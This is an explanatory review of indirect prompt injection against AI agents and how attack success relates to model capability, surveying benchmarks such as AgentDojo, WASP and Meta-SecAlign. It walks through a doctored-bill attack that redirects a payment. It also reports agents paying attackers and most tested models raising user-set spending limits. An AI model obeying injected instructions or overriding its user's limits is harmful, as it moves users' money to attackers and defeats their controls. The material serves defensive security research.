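# Agent security defenses and the capability of the underlying model

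## Agents, injected instructions and the defenses against them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls tools such as email, file storage or a payment service, reads what they return, chooses its next call, and repeats this until the task is finished. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user. An *indirect prompt injection* ("injection" for short) is an attack that hides instructions in that content to make the agent do something for the attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this agent hijacking in its technical blog *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

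Attackers already try prompt injection outside the laboratory. In July 2026, Mascellino reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments (*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In October, Mascellino described emails found by the firm Barracuda that target both the reader and the reader's AI assistant (*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026). In a March 2026 response to a government request for information, Anthropic judged that phishing and ransomware still paid most attackers better than targeting agents did, but expected this to change as companies give agents more access.

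### One bill and one injected instruction

A convenient example comes from Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, the benchmark that most research on this subject uses. In its simulated bank, a user asks the agent to pay a bill and gives only the name of a text file. One of the attacker's goals in the same bank is to have the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. If the attacker can write into the bill, the run goes like this:

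1. The harness, which is the ordinary software that runs the loop, assembles the model's input: the developer's instructions, a description of each tool, and the user's request.
2. The model outputs a call to the file-reading tool, with the file name from the request.
3. The harness runs the call and adds the file's text to the model's input. The text includes the payee's account number and the amount due. It also includes the attacker's instruction.
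4. The model processes the whole input again and outputs its next call. If the injection fails, this is a transfer to the company that sent the bill. If it works, the transfer goes to the attacker, and the model may or may not pay the real bill afterwards.
5. The harness runs the transfer and adds the bank's confirmation to the input. The model then writes its answer to the user.

The problem arises at step 3. A language model reads a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how the developer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and the model's own earlier reasoning all sit in that sequence. Developers mark the parts with role tags, which label a passage as, for example, user text or a tool result. The tags support an *instruction hierarchy*, which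 ranks developer and user instructions above anything found in tool results. But the model learns to give weight to the tags only through training, and it does not do so reliably.

Older software had a similar problem and mostly solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command and the data apart, so that the database can never run the data as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent because they have no separate internal category of "data" to protect. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Security Considerations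 for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a response from the AI company Perplexity to the same government request, that plain text plays the role of code in an agent, and some of that text arrives only while the agent is running.

The agent also cannot simply disregard the bill, because the user named neither a payee nor an amount, and the agent has to take both from text that a stranger may have written. Since even an honest bill is a request for money, filtering out anything that sounds like a command would not cleanly separate it from a doctored one. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly look like social engineering.

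### Two places to stop the payment

A *model-level defense* works at step 4, by training or prompting the model to ignore injected instructions. For example, a developer can train the model on the instruction hierarchy, or put markers around every tool result and tell the model not to obey anything between them. When this works, the agent pays the bill, the attacker gets nothing, and the user never has to approve anything. However, the defense can't guarantee this result. A model that declined the injections in the test set will probably decline similar ones, but a different wording could still get through.

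An *architectural defense* is code around the model that works between steps 4 and 5 to limit what injected text can cause, even if the model follows it. For example, the bank's code might allow transfers only to payees the user has already approved. If an injection leads the model to output a transfer to the attacker, the code blocks it. Anthropic gives nearly the same example, noting that an agent that makes payments does not necessarily need to be able to pay arbitrary recipients. It also points out that the same model failure has very different consequences in a tightly restricted environment than in one with broad access.

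Such a rule can also block legitimate payments, because a new company that sends a bill is not on the approved list. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) presents a stricter defense, which requires the recipient and the amount of any payment to appear in the user's own request. The request to pay the bill contains neither, so the agent would have to stop and ask the user to confirm. In the paper's tests, nobody answers such questions, and a run that ends in one counts as a failed task.

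The protection that code provides also depends heavily on what it restricts. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple architectural defense called a tool filter: before reading any outside content, the model lists the tools that the task needs, and the agent loses access to the rest. This works well when the user wants a summary of some emails and the attacker wants to send one. It doesn't help when the user wants to pay a bill and the attacker wants a payment, because both require the same tool. Debenedetti and colleagues found this kind of overlap in 17% of their test cases. Spending limits, similarly, protect the user only if the agent can't raise them. According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine of them got around the user's own rules and raised the spending limit.

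Some systems add a detector, a second model that scans tool results and halts the agent when it flags an injection. The detector is separate from the agent's model, but it still has to recognize the attack, and it doesn't limit what an injection can do once missed. Developers combine these methods. Anthropic, for example, lists training for robustness, classifiers that look for attacks, and permission prompts in the product.

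Xu and colleagues traced how six systems handled the same banking task under attack. All six were built on Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. The user's task involved changing a password, and the attacker wanted money.

| System | What happened |
|---|---|
| No defense | The agent sent money to the attacker |
| DRIFT | The agent sent money to the attacker |
| Progent | The policy blocked the transfer |
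| IPIGuard | The agent made no transfer |
| CaMeL | The run stopped with an empty answer |
| CapLite | The agent changed the password and made no transfer |

A single run is only anecdotal evidence, but it illustrates two points. First, a defense can stop the attacker without serving the user, for example by returning an empty answer. Second, an architectural defense can fail. DRIFT, Progent, IPIGuard and CaMeL all have the agent's own model write a *security artifact*, meaning a program, policy, graph or list that code then enforces. If the model writes a bad artifact, the code can enforce it perfectly and still let the attack through.

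### How AgentDojo keeps score

AgentDojo has four suites of tasks, each with its own simulated tools and data. Within a suite it pairs every user task with every attacker goal (an "injection task"). The first version looked like this:

| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
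| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (transfers, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Version 1.2.2, which Xu and colleagues used, keeps the 97 user tasks but has 949 pairs of user and injection tasks, an increase of 320. The additional pairs seem to come from Workspace. CAISI's extended version of the benchmark, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, added Workspace injection tasks about mass data theft, and the original project later adopted them. Eight more injection tasks, each paired with 40 user tasks, would account for the exact increase.

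Researchers report three numbers from these runs:

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present. In version 1.2.2 that is a share of 97.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes while an injection is present, which here means a share of the 949 pairs. Debenedetti and colleagues add the condition that the attack has no side effects, so a run in which the agent pays both the bill and the attacker does not qualify.
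- *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs, or of attack attempts, in which the attacker's goal is achieved. On AgentDojo the unit is normally the pair, with one run each.

Short programs score the agent. One checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated bank or inbox to see whether the agent did the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that can hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. They place the attacker's text in tool results that the agent needs to read for its task, so the scores measure what happens once an injection has reached the agent, not how often attackers get one that far.

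A low attack success rate can mean that the agent hardly does anything. With DRIFT around it, IBM's Granite-4.2-8B suffered no successful attacks in the tests by Xu and colleagues, but it also completed only 4.7% of the attacked user tasks. Benign utility and utility under attack are also hard to compare, because they weight the suites differently. If the extra pairs are all in Workspace, that suite supplies 59% of the pairs but only 41% of the user tasks. An injection is unlikely to help an agent do its job, so the difference in weighting probably explains why CaMeL averages 27.2% utility under attack but only 24.9% benign utility in the same study.

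Attack success rates also depend on the number of tries. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times on five injection tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80%. Public competitions use another unit, the individual attempt. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people against 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. A percentage of attempts in such a competition is not comparable to a percentage of AgentDojo pairs.

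### Four things called capability

Capability, meaning how well a model does tasks in general, is about as hard to define as security. Studies of injection measure it in at least four ways.

*Parameter count* is the number of adjustable weights in a model. It is easy to look up and allows a fairly clean comparison within one family of models, but it can be very misleading across families. In the undefended runs of Xu and colleagues, Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B has a benign utility of 72.2%, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with about three times as many parameters, has 20.6%.

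*Benchmark score* is the share of a set of test tasks that a model gets right. It comes closer to what people mean by capability, although it depends on which tasks are in the test. Benign utility is one such score.

*Release generation* compares a developer's newer models with its older ones. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B are nominally the same size, but their benign utility in those runs is 33.0% and 90.7%. Developers change many things between releases, often including training against injections, so a newer model may resist better for reasons that have little to do with capability. The improvement can also be limited to known attacks. CAISI found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. Red-teamers then wrote new attacks for the upgraded model, and the strongest had an 81% success rate on held-out Workspace tasks, compared with 11% for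 the strongest old attack. An *adaptive attack* is one that its authors revise in response to how the defended agent behaves.

*Reasoning time* is how much intermediate text a model produces before it acts. A developer can often adjust this without changing the weights, so the same model can be stronger or weaker by this measure from one run to the next. Xu and colleagues turned reasoning off for all 15 of their models, so their results don't show its effect.

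These measures are often correlated, since newer models tend to score higher and reason for longer, but a finding about one may not hold for the others. CAISI reports that the number of successful attacks in the 13-model competition did not vary consistently with capability.

### Two questions about better models

One question is whether stronger models have higher or lower *susceptibility*, the likelihood that a model starts following an injected instruction, whether or not it finishes. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were easier to attack, but their attack success rate counts only attacks that the agent completed.

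The other question is whether architectural defenses reduce utility more for weaker models than for stronger ones. This can be measured by comparing each model's utility with and without the defense. A weak model may have trouble writing the program or policy that the defense needs, or planning a task within the defense's rules.

Whether a model resists injected instructions and whether it can still do its task under a defense are separate questions, because declining an injected instruction and writing a working program are different skills. Even if stronger models almost never pay the attacker, we still wouldn't know whether a small model, perhaps one running on a phone, could get the legitimate bill paid once code restricts its transfers.

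High resistance to injected instructions would not make an architectural defense unnecessary. If an injection works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 doctored bills has about a 63% chance of getting at least one paid. Whether that risk justifies an architectural defense depends on the defense's drawbacks for the model in question.

The reverse inference also fails. Even if strong models lost almost no performance under an architectural defense, they could still be very easy to redirect without one, so the bank's agent could be vulnerable if someone deployed it with the payee check turned off.

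## Being persuaded and being able to carry out the attack

For an injection to succeed, the model must start following it and must then complete the attacker's task. The attack success rate combines the two:

attack success rate = P(start) × P(finish | start)

P(start) is the model's susceptibility. P(finish | start) is the share of started attacks that the model completes, which depends largely on its capability. If the doctored bill persuades an agent to pay the attacker but the model garbles the account number, AgentDojo scores the run as a failed attack, just as it would if the model had ignored the injection.

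In a hypothetical example, a weak model starts following the injection in 60% of runs and completes the attack in 20% of those, so its attack success rate is 12%. A strong model starts in only 30% of runs but completes the attack in 90% of those, for a rate of 27%. The strong model is half as susceptible, but attacks on it succeed more than twice as often. To bring its rate below 12%, it would have to start in fewer than about 13% of runs.

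An operator can judge an agent's current risk from the product of the two factors, but needs to know each factor separately to predict the risk after an upgrade. If the weak model's developer made it better at calling tools, so that it also finished 90% of the attacks it started, without changing its susceptibility, its attack success rate would rise from 12% to 54%.

The equation holds by definition, but both of its factors depend on the attacker's goal as well as the model. In the tests that *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports, the attacker had up to 64 attempts at each task. Attacks that only aimed to change the agent's answer succeeded on 41% of tasks against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, while attacks that aimed to change something in an application succeeded on 8%. For DeepSeek V3.1, the figures were 97% and 90%. Changing an application probably takes more steps, but it is also more obviously harmful,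 so the success rates alone don't show whether Sonnet 5 declined these tasks or tried and failed.

### Why better models looked easier to attack in 2024

Debenedetti and colleagues compared the benign utility of ten models, all released by mid-2024, with their attack success rates. Cohere's Command R+ had the lowest benign utility, 25.4%, and also the lowest attack success rate, 1.0%. GPT-4o completed 69.0% of user tasks, and 47.7% of the attacks on it succeeded. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.79. The clearest exception is Claude 3 Opus, with a benign utility of 66.6% and an attack success rate of 11.3%. Debenedetti and colleagues called the trend a form of inverse scaling, in which models get worse at something as they become more capable in general.

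Their explanation was that models with low utility often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection has worked. In the equation, this would mean that the weak models had a low P(finish | start). This was a conjecture, because their scores don't show how often a model started, but the results for one attacker goal support it. The agent had to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so the attack success rate was 0%.

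Other numbers in the same paper suggest that some weak models ignored the injections. An agent that repeatedly tried and failed to carry out the attacker's task would probably also fail at some of the user's tasks. Command R+'s utility barely changed, from 25.4% without attacks to 25.1% with them. Llama 3 70B also had low utility without attacks, but its utility fell from 34.5% to 18.3% under attack, and 20.0% of the attacks on it succeeded. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the low attack success rates of weak models in 2024 had more than one cause.

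The trend is now mostly of historical interest. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on tasks adapted from AgentDojo. Injections in tool results succeeded at most 2.2% of the time against the five models with a benign utility above 85%. DeepSeek V3.2, which had a benign utility of 80.1%, had the highest attack success rate, at 65.4%.

### Starting without finishing

The web-agent benchmark *WASP* measures both whether an injection diverts an agent and whether the agent completes the attack. Its agents work on copies of GitLab, a site for sharing code, and the forum Reddit. The attacker can write posts and comments on these sites but cannot otherwise change them. For each of 84 test cases, a language model judges whether the injection diverted the agent from the user's task, and a program checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. Injections diverted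 agents in up to 86% of cases, but no agent achieved the attacker's goal in more than 17%, a result the abstract calls "security by incompetence".

Two OpenAI models tested in the same tool-calling setup show the effect most clearly. GPT-4o-mini went off course in 45 of the 84 cases and never completed the attacker's goal. The reasoning model o1 went off course in 72 cases and completed the attacker's goal in 14. Putting the developer's instructions to o1 in a different type of message reduced its diversions by about a third, to 49, but reduced completed attacks only to 13. In that setting o1 was about as susceptible as GPT-4o-mini, so nearly all of the difference in attack success came from o1's greater ability to finish the attacker's task.

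The researchers also read GPT-4o's runs step by step to see where the attacks failed. In nearly half of the runs, the model's first action after it encountered the injection served the attacker's goal. Sometimes it then returned to the user's task, but often it got confused and took irrelevant actions, even while its written reasoning was still directed at the attacker's goal.

One of the user tasks behind these results is to post a fixed comment on a GitLab issue. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can do this without reading the issue's description, which contains the injection. The results therefore also depend on whether the agent reads the injected text at all, which can make an agent look less susceptible than it is. In the paper's modified benchmark, the agent has to read the description to choose between two comments.

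The models are also old, dating from 2024 and early 2025. *ceLLMate* (2025) criticizes *WASP*'s fixed attacks because they rarely succeed end to end and newer models are increasingly trained against injection. A low end-to-end success rate in early 2025 mostly meant that models couldn't complete the attack, but the same rate from a current model could well mean that it resisted the injection.

### When a low attack rate says little

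*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 14 simulated fields of work, counting an attack as successful only if the agent achieved the malicious goal in full. The agent running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, completed only 36.2% of user tasks when no attack was present, while every other agent completed at least 78.5%. Its attack success rate for injections, which here include text planted in tool descriptions, was 28.5%, the third lowest of eight agents.

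The results behind this average differ widely between fields. This table compares GPT-OSS-120B with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the same agent software. All figures are percentages.

| Field | GPT-OSS-120B: benign utility | GPT-OSS-120B: injections that succeeded | GPT-5.4: benign utility | GPT-5.4: injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer relations | 4.2 | 9.3 | 78.8 | 53.8 |
| Workflow (email, documents, payments) | 56.8 | 7.2 | 79.8 | 50.8 |
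| Finance | 12.8 | 33.6 | 96.6 | 35.9 |
| Telecom | 65.0 | 53.1 | 71.8 | 20.8 |
| Medical | 35.8 | 62.1 | 86.1 | 37.5 |

In telecom, the two models are about equally good at the user's tasks, but injections succeed against GPT-OSS-120B two and a half times as often as against the other model. In customer relations, GPT-OSS-120B can do almost none of the user's tasks, and it appears much safer than the other model. One would expect both results if GPT-OSS-120B were easier to persuade but often not capable enough to carry out the attack.

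The finance and medical rows fit this pattern less well, because GPT-OSS-120B does poorly on the user's tasks there, yet injections still succeed often. A likely reason is that the attacker's tasks are sometimes easier than the user's. Results for direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, support this explanation. In customer relations, GPT-OSS-120B carried out 38.9% of direct attacks but only 4.2% of ordinary tasks, so a model can fail at most ordinary tasks and still be able to do harm. Direct attacks don't measure whether a model follows instructions injected by a third party, and their goals differ from those of injections, so dividing 9.3% by 38.9% would not give the model's susceptibility to injection.

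Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-120B's low attack rate in the workflow field largely reflects weak task completion and should not count as security. They point out that the model completed the user's task in only 43 of 107 runs with an injection, but in all 77 runs with a direct attack. Weak task completion probably explains only part of the low rate. Fewer than ten of the 107 injections succeeded, so in more than 30 runs the model completed the user's task and the attack still failed. In those runs the model may have ignored the injection, never reached it, or tried to follow it and failed, and the published scores don't distinguish these cases.

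Sehwag and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. They write that low attack success rates are "less informative" for models with low utility, since failed attacks often reflect limited ability. Their study also contains a way to check this. In one condition the attacker's goal is in a tool result, as in an ordinary injection. In another, the researchers add the same goal to the user's own request, which the model has much more reason to obey. The attacker's success rate in that condition is a rough ceiling on what the model is able and willing to do. Here are five of the ten models, again in percentages:

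| Model | Benign utility | Attack success, goal in a tool result | Attack success, goal in the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 44.0 | 1.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.6 | 18.7 | 29.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.8 | 11.1 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.1 | 65.4 | 65.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.8 | 2.1 | 75.7 |

By the usual measure, DeepSeek V3.2 is 3.5 times as easy to attack as Qwen3-32B. But Qwen3-32B achieves the attacker's goal only 29.8% of the time even when the request appears to come from the user. Injections are 63% as effective as such a request on Qwen3-32B and almost 100% as effective on DeepSeek V3.2, so by this comparison DeepSeek V3.2 is only about 1.6 times as susceptible. The correction is crude, because a model may refuse a harmful request from its user and has to do the user's original task in the same run.

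The same check shows that a low-utility model can also be resistant. The utility of o3 is as low as that of Qwen3-32B, but o3 achieved the attacker's goal in 33.5% of runs when the goal was in the user's request and in 1.8% when it was in a tool result. Its attack success rate was 34.0% when the injection arrived in a reply to the agent's own question. Since o3 was able to carry out many of these attacks, inability cannot be the main reason that its rate for tool results was only 1.8%.

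A small model may also not follow the injection. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B on 43 attacks. The model reached the injected text in 41 of them, completed the user's task 72% of the time, and never followed an injection. The paper attributes an earlier figure of 62.8% for the same model largely to attack text that never reached the model and to a scoring fault. With 41 exposures, the true rate of following injections could be as high as about 7%. The model's performance on the user tasks suggests that incompetence does not explain the result.

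### What a fair comparison needs

To compare the susceptibility of weak and strong models, a study should score attempts separately from completions, which is difficult because someone has to decide what counts as an attempt. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applies two judging methods to the same 14,560 runs. The counts are close for complete successes (819 and 772) but far apart for partial compliance (298 and 1,060). If full and partial successes together count as starts, the agent finished 73% of the attacks it started by the first method and 42% by the second.

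A benchmark can partly avoid the problem by focusing on whether the agent leaves its task. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tests six frontier models this way and finds them susceptible in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures are closer to P(start), but they give less information about the damage that would follow.

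The attacker's tasks should also be no harder than the user's. Otherwise a model can be good enough to deploy and still look secure because the attacker's task was too hard for it. AgentDojo's attacker goals take between one and twenty steps, and a weak model has many more chances to fail in twenty steps than in one. Where tasks can't be matched in difficulty, researchers can give the model the attacker's task as an ordinary user request and measure how often it completes the task, as in the check above.

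Finally, a study should report utility as well as attack success. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 had an attack success rate of 25.2%, close to the 28.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, but it completed 80.8% of user tasks, more than twice as many as GPT-OSS-120B. Without the utility figures, the two agents would look about equally good. The same problem arises with small models that have a defense around them.

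None of the four main studies here meets all three conditions:

- *WASP* scores attempts separately and reports utility under attack, but its designers chose easy user tasks and attacker goals that mostly take several steps.
- Debenedetti and colleagues report utility both with and without attacks, but they don't score attempts, and their attacker goals vary widely in difficulty.
- Chen and colleagues report benign utility and count only full successes. They selected attacks that had already worked on a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1, so the goals were within reach of a strong model but not necessarily of a weak one.
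- Sehwag and colleagues come closest. They report utility, use a language model to label how agents respond to attacks, and test the attacker's goals as user requests, although they don't match the difficulty of the two sets of tasks.

Less visible scoring rules also matter. In the AgentDojo runs in *Heads of Security* (2026), a run that exceeds a token limit counts as a failure for both the user and the attacker. The limit keeps the experiment manageable, and the paper excludes tasks that could exceed it on the undefended model. But a model that keeps generating text until it reaches the limit is still credited with stopping the attack. In public competitions, results also depend on how persistent the human attackers are. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) divides successful attacks by all chats participants held with a model, so each chat that someone abandons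 early lowers the attack success rate.

Tests of architectural defenses can avoid the problem by assuming that the injection has worked. To test its browser sandbox, *ceLLMate* replaces the hijacked agent with 12 scripts that directly attempt the GitLab attacker goals from *WASP*. The scripts act like an agent that is always persuaded and always able to carry out the attack, so the result doesn't depend on any particular model's susceptibility or competence. The sandbox blocked all 12.

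## Size and susceptibility within one model family

Since at least 2023, researchers have argued that larger models should be easier to redirect. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Larger models follow instructions better than smaller ones.
2. An injection is an instruction.
3. Models do not reliably use the source of an instruction to decide whether to follow it.
4. Larger models therefore follow more injections.

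Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, suggested that models with a better grasp of context and instructions could be more susceptible. The *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) made the same claim under the heading "Bigger Is Not Better!". *Silent Egress* (2026) argued that a model that followed instructions perfectly would carry out injected ones exactly as written, but it did not test this, since its experiments used a single model with 7 billion parameters.

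The limiting case of a perfect instruction follower is unclear because an attacked agent has more than one instruction to follow. If the user wants a bill paid and the injection asks for a second payment, the model could make both. But if the developer has also told it to ignore commands in tool results, it can't obey both the developer and the injection. Which one it obeys depends on how much weight it gives each source, not on how well it follows instructions. Premise 3 covers this weighting.

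Premise 3 is also the one that training could make false. If a model learned to give tool results no authority, its skill at following instructions would mostly benefit the user. In 2023, Li, Peng and colleagues already urged developers to work on models' ability to discern which instructions to follow.

Larger models might gain more from adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models learned more from each example of this training, although size alone did not guarantee robustness. The experiments covered attacks on text classifiers and harmful requests from users, so they are only indirect evidence about prompt injections.

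### The Inverse Scaling Prize task

An early test of the argument came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, including one called Prompt Injection. In each of its 1,000 examples, the model is told to repeat or capitalize some sentences and not to follow any instructions in them. It then sees several worked examples, followed by a sentence that contains a command. The correct response is to repeat or capitalize this sentence like the others.

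The score is the model's loss on the correct continuation, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, so lower is better. The contest's models were trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs (arithmetic operations). Loss was high in the smallest models, fell until about 10^21 FLOPs, and then rose in every series of models.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the smallest models couldn't do even the basic task, that somewhat larger ones could copy the pattern in the worked examples, and that the largest began to follow the injected command. The models with the highest loss at large scales came from two series, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, that had received further training after learning to predict text. That fits premise 1, since this kind of training makes models better at following instructions.

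However, a loss-based score is weak evidence of how models behave. Suppose a model gives the correct continuation a probability of 10%, and a larger model gives it 1%. The loss doubles, from 2.3 to 4.6, but if both models rank the same wrong continuation highest, they will behave identically. McKenzie and colleagues note that the trend could partly reflect larger models becoming more confident in wrong answers. The other ten winning tasks used accuracy, which doesn't have this problem.

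The setting was also quite different from that of a modern agent. Most of the models had only learned to predict text, and the command was in the same block of text as the real instructions, with no role tag marking it as data. The result is therefore mainly of historical interest. It showed that a larger model could do worse on such a task even when the prompt included instructions about what to ignore.

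### What a family comparison holds fixed

Newer studies compare several sizes of one model family, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen3. Models in a family usually share an architecture, a chat format with the same role tags, and much of their training data. Comparing them avoids some of the largest differences between developers, such as whether a developer trains against injection.

Comparing models within one family doesn't completely isolate the effect of size. Developers may train the small models on the outputs of the large ones, or give them less post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One family name can also cover several releases. The comparison also doesn't separate whether a model starts to carry out an attack from whether it can finish, although tests where the attacker wants something trivial, such as a particular word in the answer, mostly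 avoid this problem.

### Llama models before and after defensive training

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) compared three Llama models in *Meta-SecAlign*: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, in order of increasing skill at following instructions. They would have preferred to put models of different sizes through the same complete post-training recipe but lacked the computing resources, so they assumed that Meta had used similar recipes and data for all three.

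Without defensive training, the strongest model, Llama-3.3-70B, had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark kept in the comparison, as the instruction-following argument predicts. But Llama-3.1-70B has the same number of parameters, so the difference between the two 70B models can't be due to size. It probably comes from changes in post-training between the releases, which makes the assumption of similar training recipes doubtful for this pair.

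Chen and colleagues then trained all three models to answer the user's request and ignore a second request planted in the data. The attack success rate fell for every model on these benchmarks, and the drop was large against fixed attacks. The rate for Llama-3.3-70B fell from 99.7% to 4.0% on SEP, a set of 9,160 general requests with an injected question or command, and from 14.7% to 1.9% on the 949 pairs in AgentDojo.

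The training also seems to have made the model better at treating commands as data. Llama-3.3-70B was asked to rewrite 804 sentences that each told someone to do something. It rewrote 19.8% of them correctly before the training and 78.9% after. In the other cases, it followed the command or made some other mistake. So premise 3 does not describe a fixed property of large models.

An adaptive attack gives a less reassuring picture. It uses the model's own weights to search for text that makes the injection work, with up to 500 rounds of search on each of 208 inputs. The attacker only wants the reply to begin with a particular word, which even a small model can easily do. These are the attack success rates, as percentages of inputs:

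| Model | No defensive training | SecAlign (an earlier method) | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 28.8 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.1 | 53.8 | 47.1 |

Meta-SecAlign lowered the attack success rate by about three quarters for the 8B model but only by about half for the 70B model, so the gap between them grew from 11 percentage points to 26. If larger models always learned more from defensive training, the gap should have shrunk. However, the two models come from different releases and were trained with different learning rates, which may explain the result, or the search may work better on the larger model. Still, this is the best evidence here that a larger model can be easier to persuade, because a model's ability to finish the attack hardly affects the result.

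Chen and colleagues also applied the training to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.6-27B, which differ in release as well as size. The results before training show how much the choice of test matters:

| Measure (%) | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3.6-27B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3.6-27B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo benign utility | 43.3 | 89.7 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| AgentDojo attack success | 3.4 | 26.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
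| SEP attack success | 97.3 | 98.9 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| TaskTracker attack success | 13.9 | 30.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded almost eight times as often against the larger model. On SEP, where following the injection only means writing some extra text, the two models were about equally easy to attack. Since the small model followed injected instructions on SEP, its low attack success rate on AgentDojo probably reflects its difficulty with multi-step tasks.

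The two models may still differ in susceptibility. SEP counts an attack as successful if any of six versions works, which pushes both models' attack success rates close to 100% and could hide a gap. The attacks in TaskTracker, a set of about 31,000 requests, also require only a text response, but each is tried in one version. There, the larger model's attack success rate was about twice the smaller model's. After training, both rates were close to zero.

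### Document rankers

A search engine can use a language model to rank documents by how well they answer a query. Anyone who writes one of those documents can plant an instruction in it. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on five sizes of Qwen3 and four of Google's Gemma 3.

The procedure has two stages. First the model chooses the most relevant of two or four documents. Then the researchers add the attack to a document that the model did not choose, and run the model again. The attack succeeds if the model now picks that document. One kind of attack tries to replace the ranking task with another task, and the other tries to change what counts as relevant. Each rate comes from up to 4,096 cases. The following figures are for attack text at the end of the document:

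| Model | Two documents, task replaced (%) | Two documents, criterion changed (%) | Four documents, task replaced (%) | Four documents, criterion changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.9 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6 | 3.3 | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7 | 8.0 | 87.2 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0 | 98.2 | 88.9 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9 | 95.4 | 90.0 | 96.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.6 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 0.4 |
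| Gemma-3-4B | 61.2 | 38.2 | 56.0 | 39.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1 | 71.0 | 94.9 | 90.5 |

Success rates mostly rise with size. The trend is fairly steady for Gemma 3 but irregular for Qwen3. In the first column, the smallest Qwen3 model has the highest rate in its family, 99.9%. In the second column, the rate falls from 75.3% to 3.3% between the two smallest Qwen3 models, then jumps from 8.0% to 98.2% between 8B and 14B. A smooth effect of size on susceptibility would not produce this pattern.

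Some of the irregularity may come from the software and hardware. Yin and colleagues repeated another group's experiments, and most of their figures agree well with the earlier ones. However, they measured 8.0% for Qwen3-8B in the second column, where the earlier group had measured 26.8%. Differences of a few points between neighboring sizes therefore mean little.

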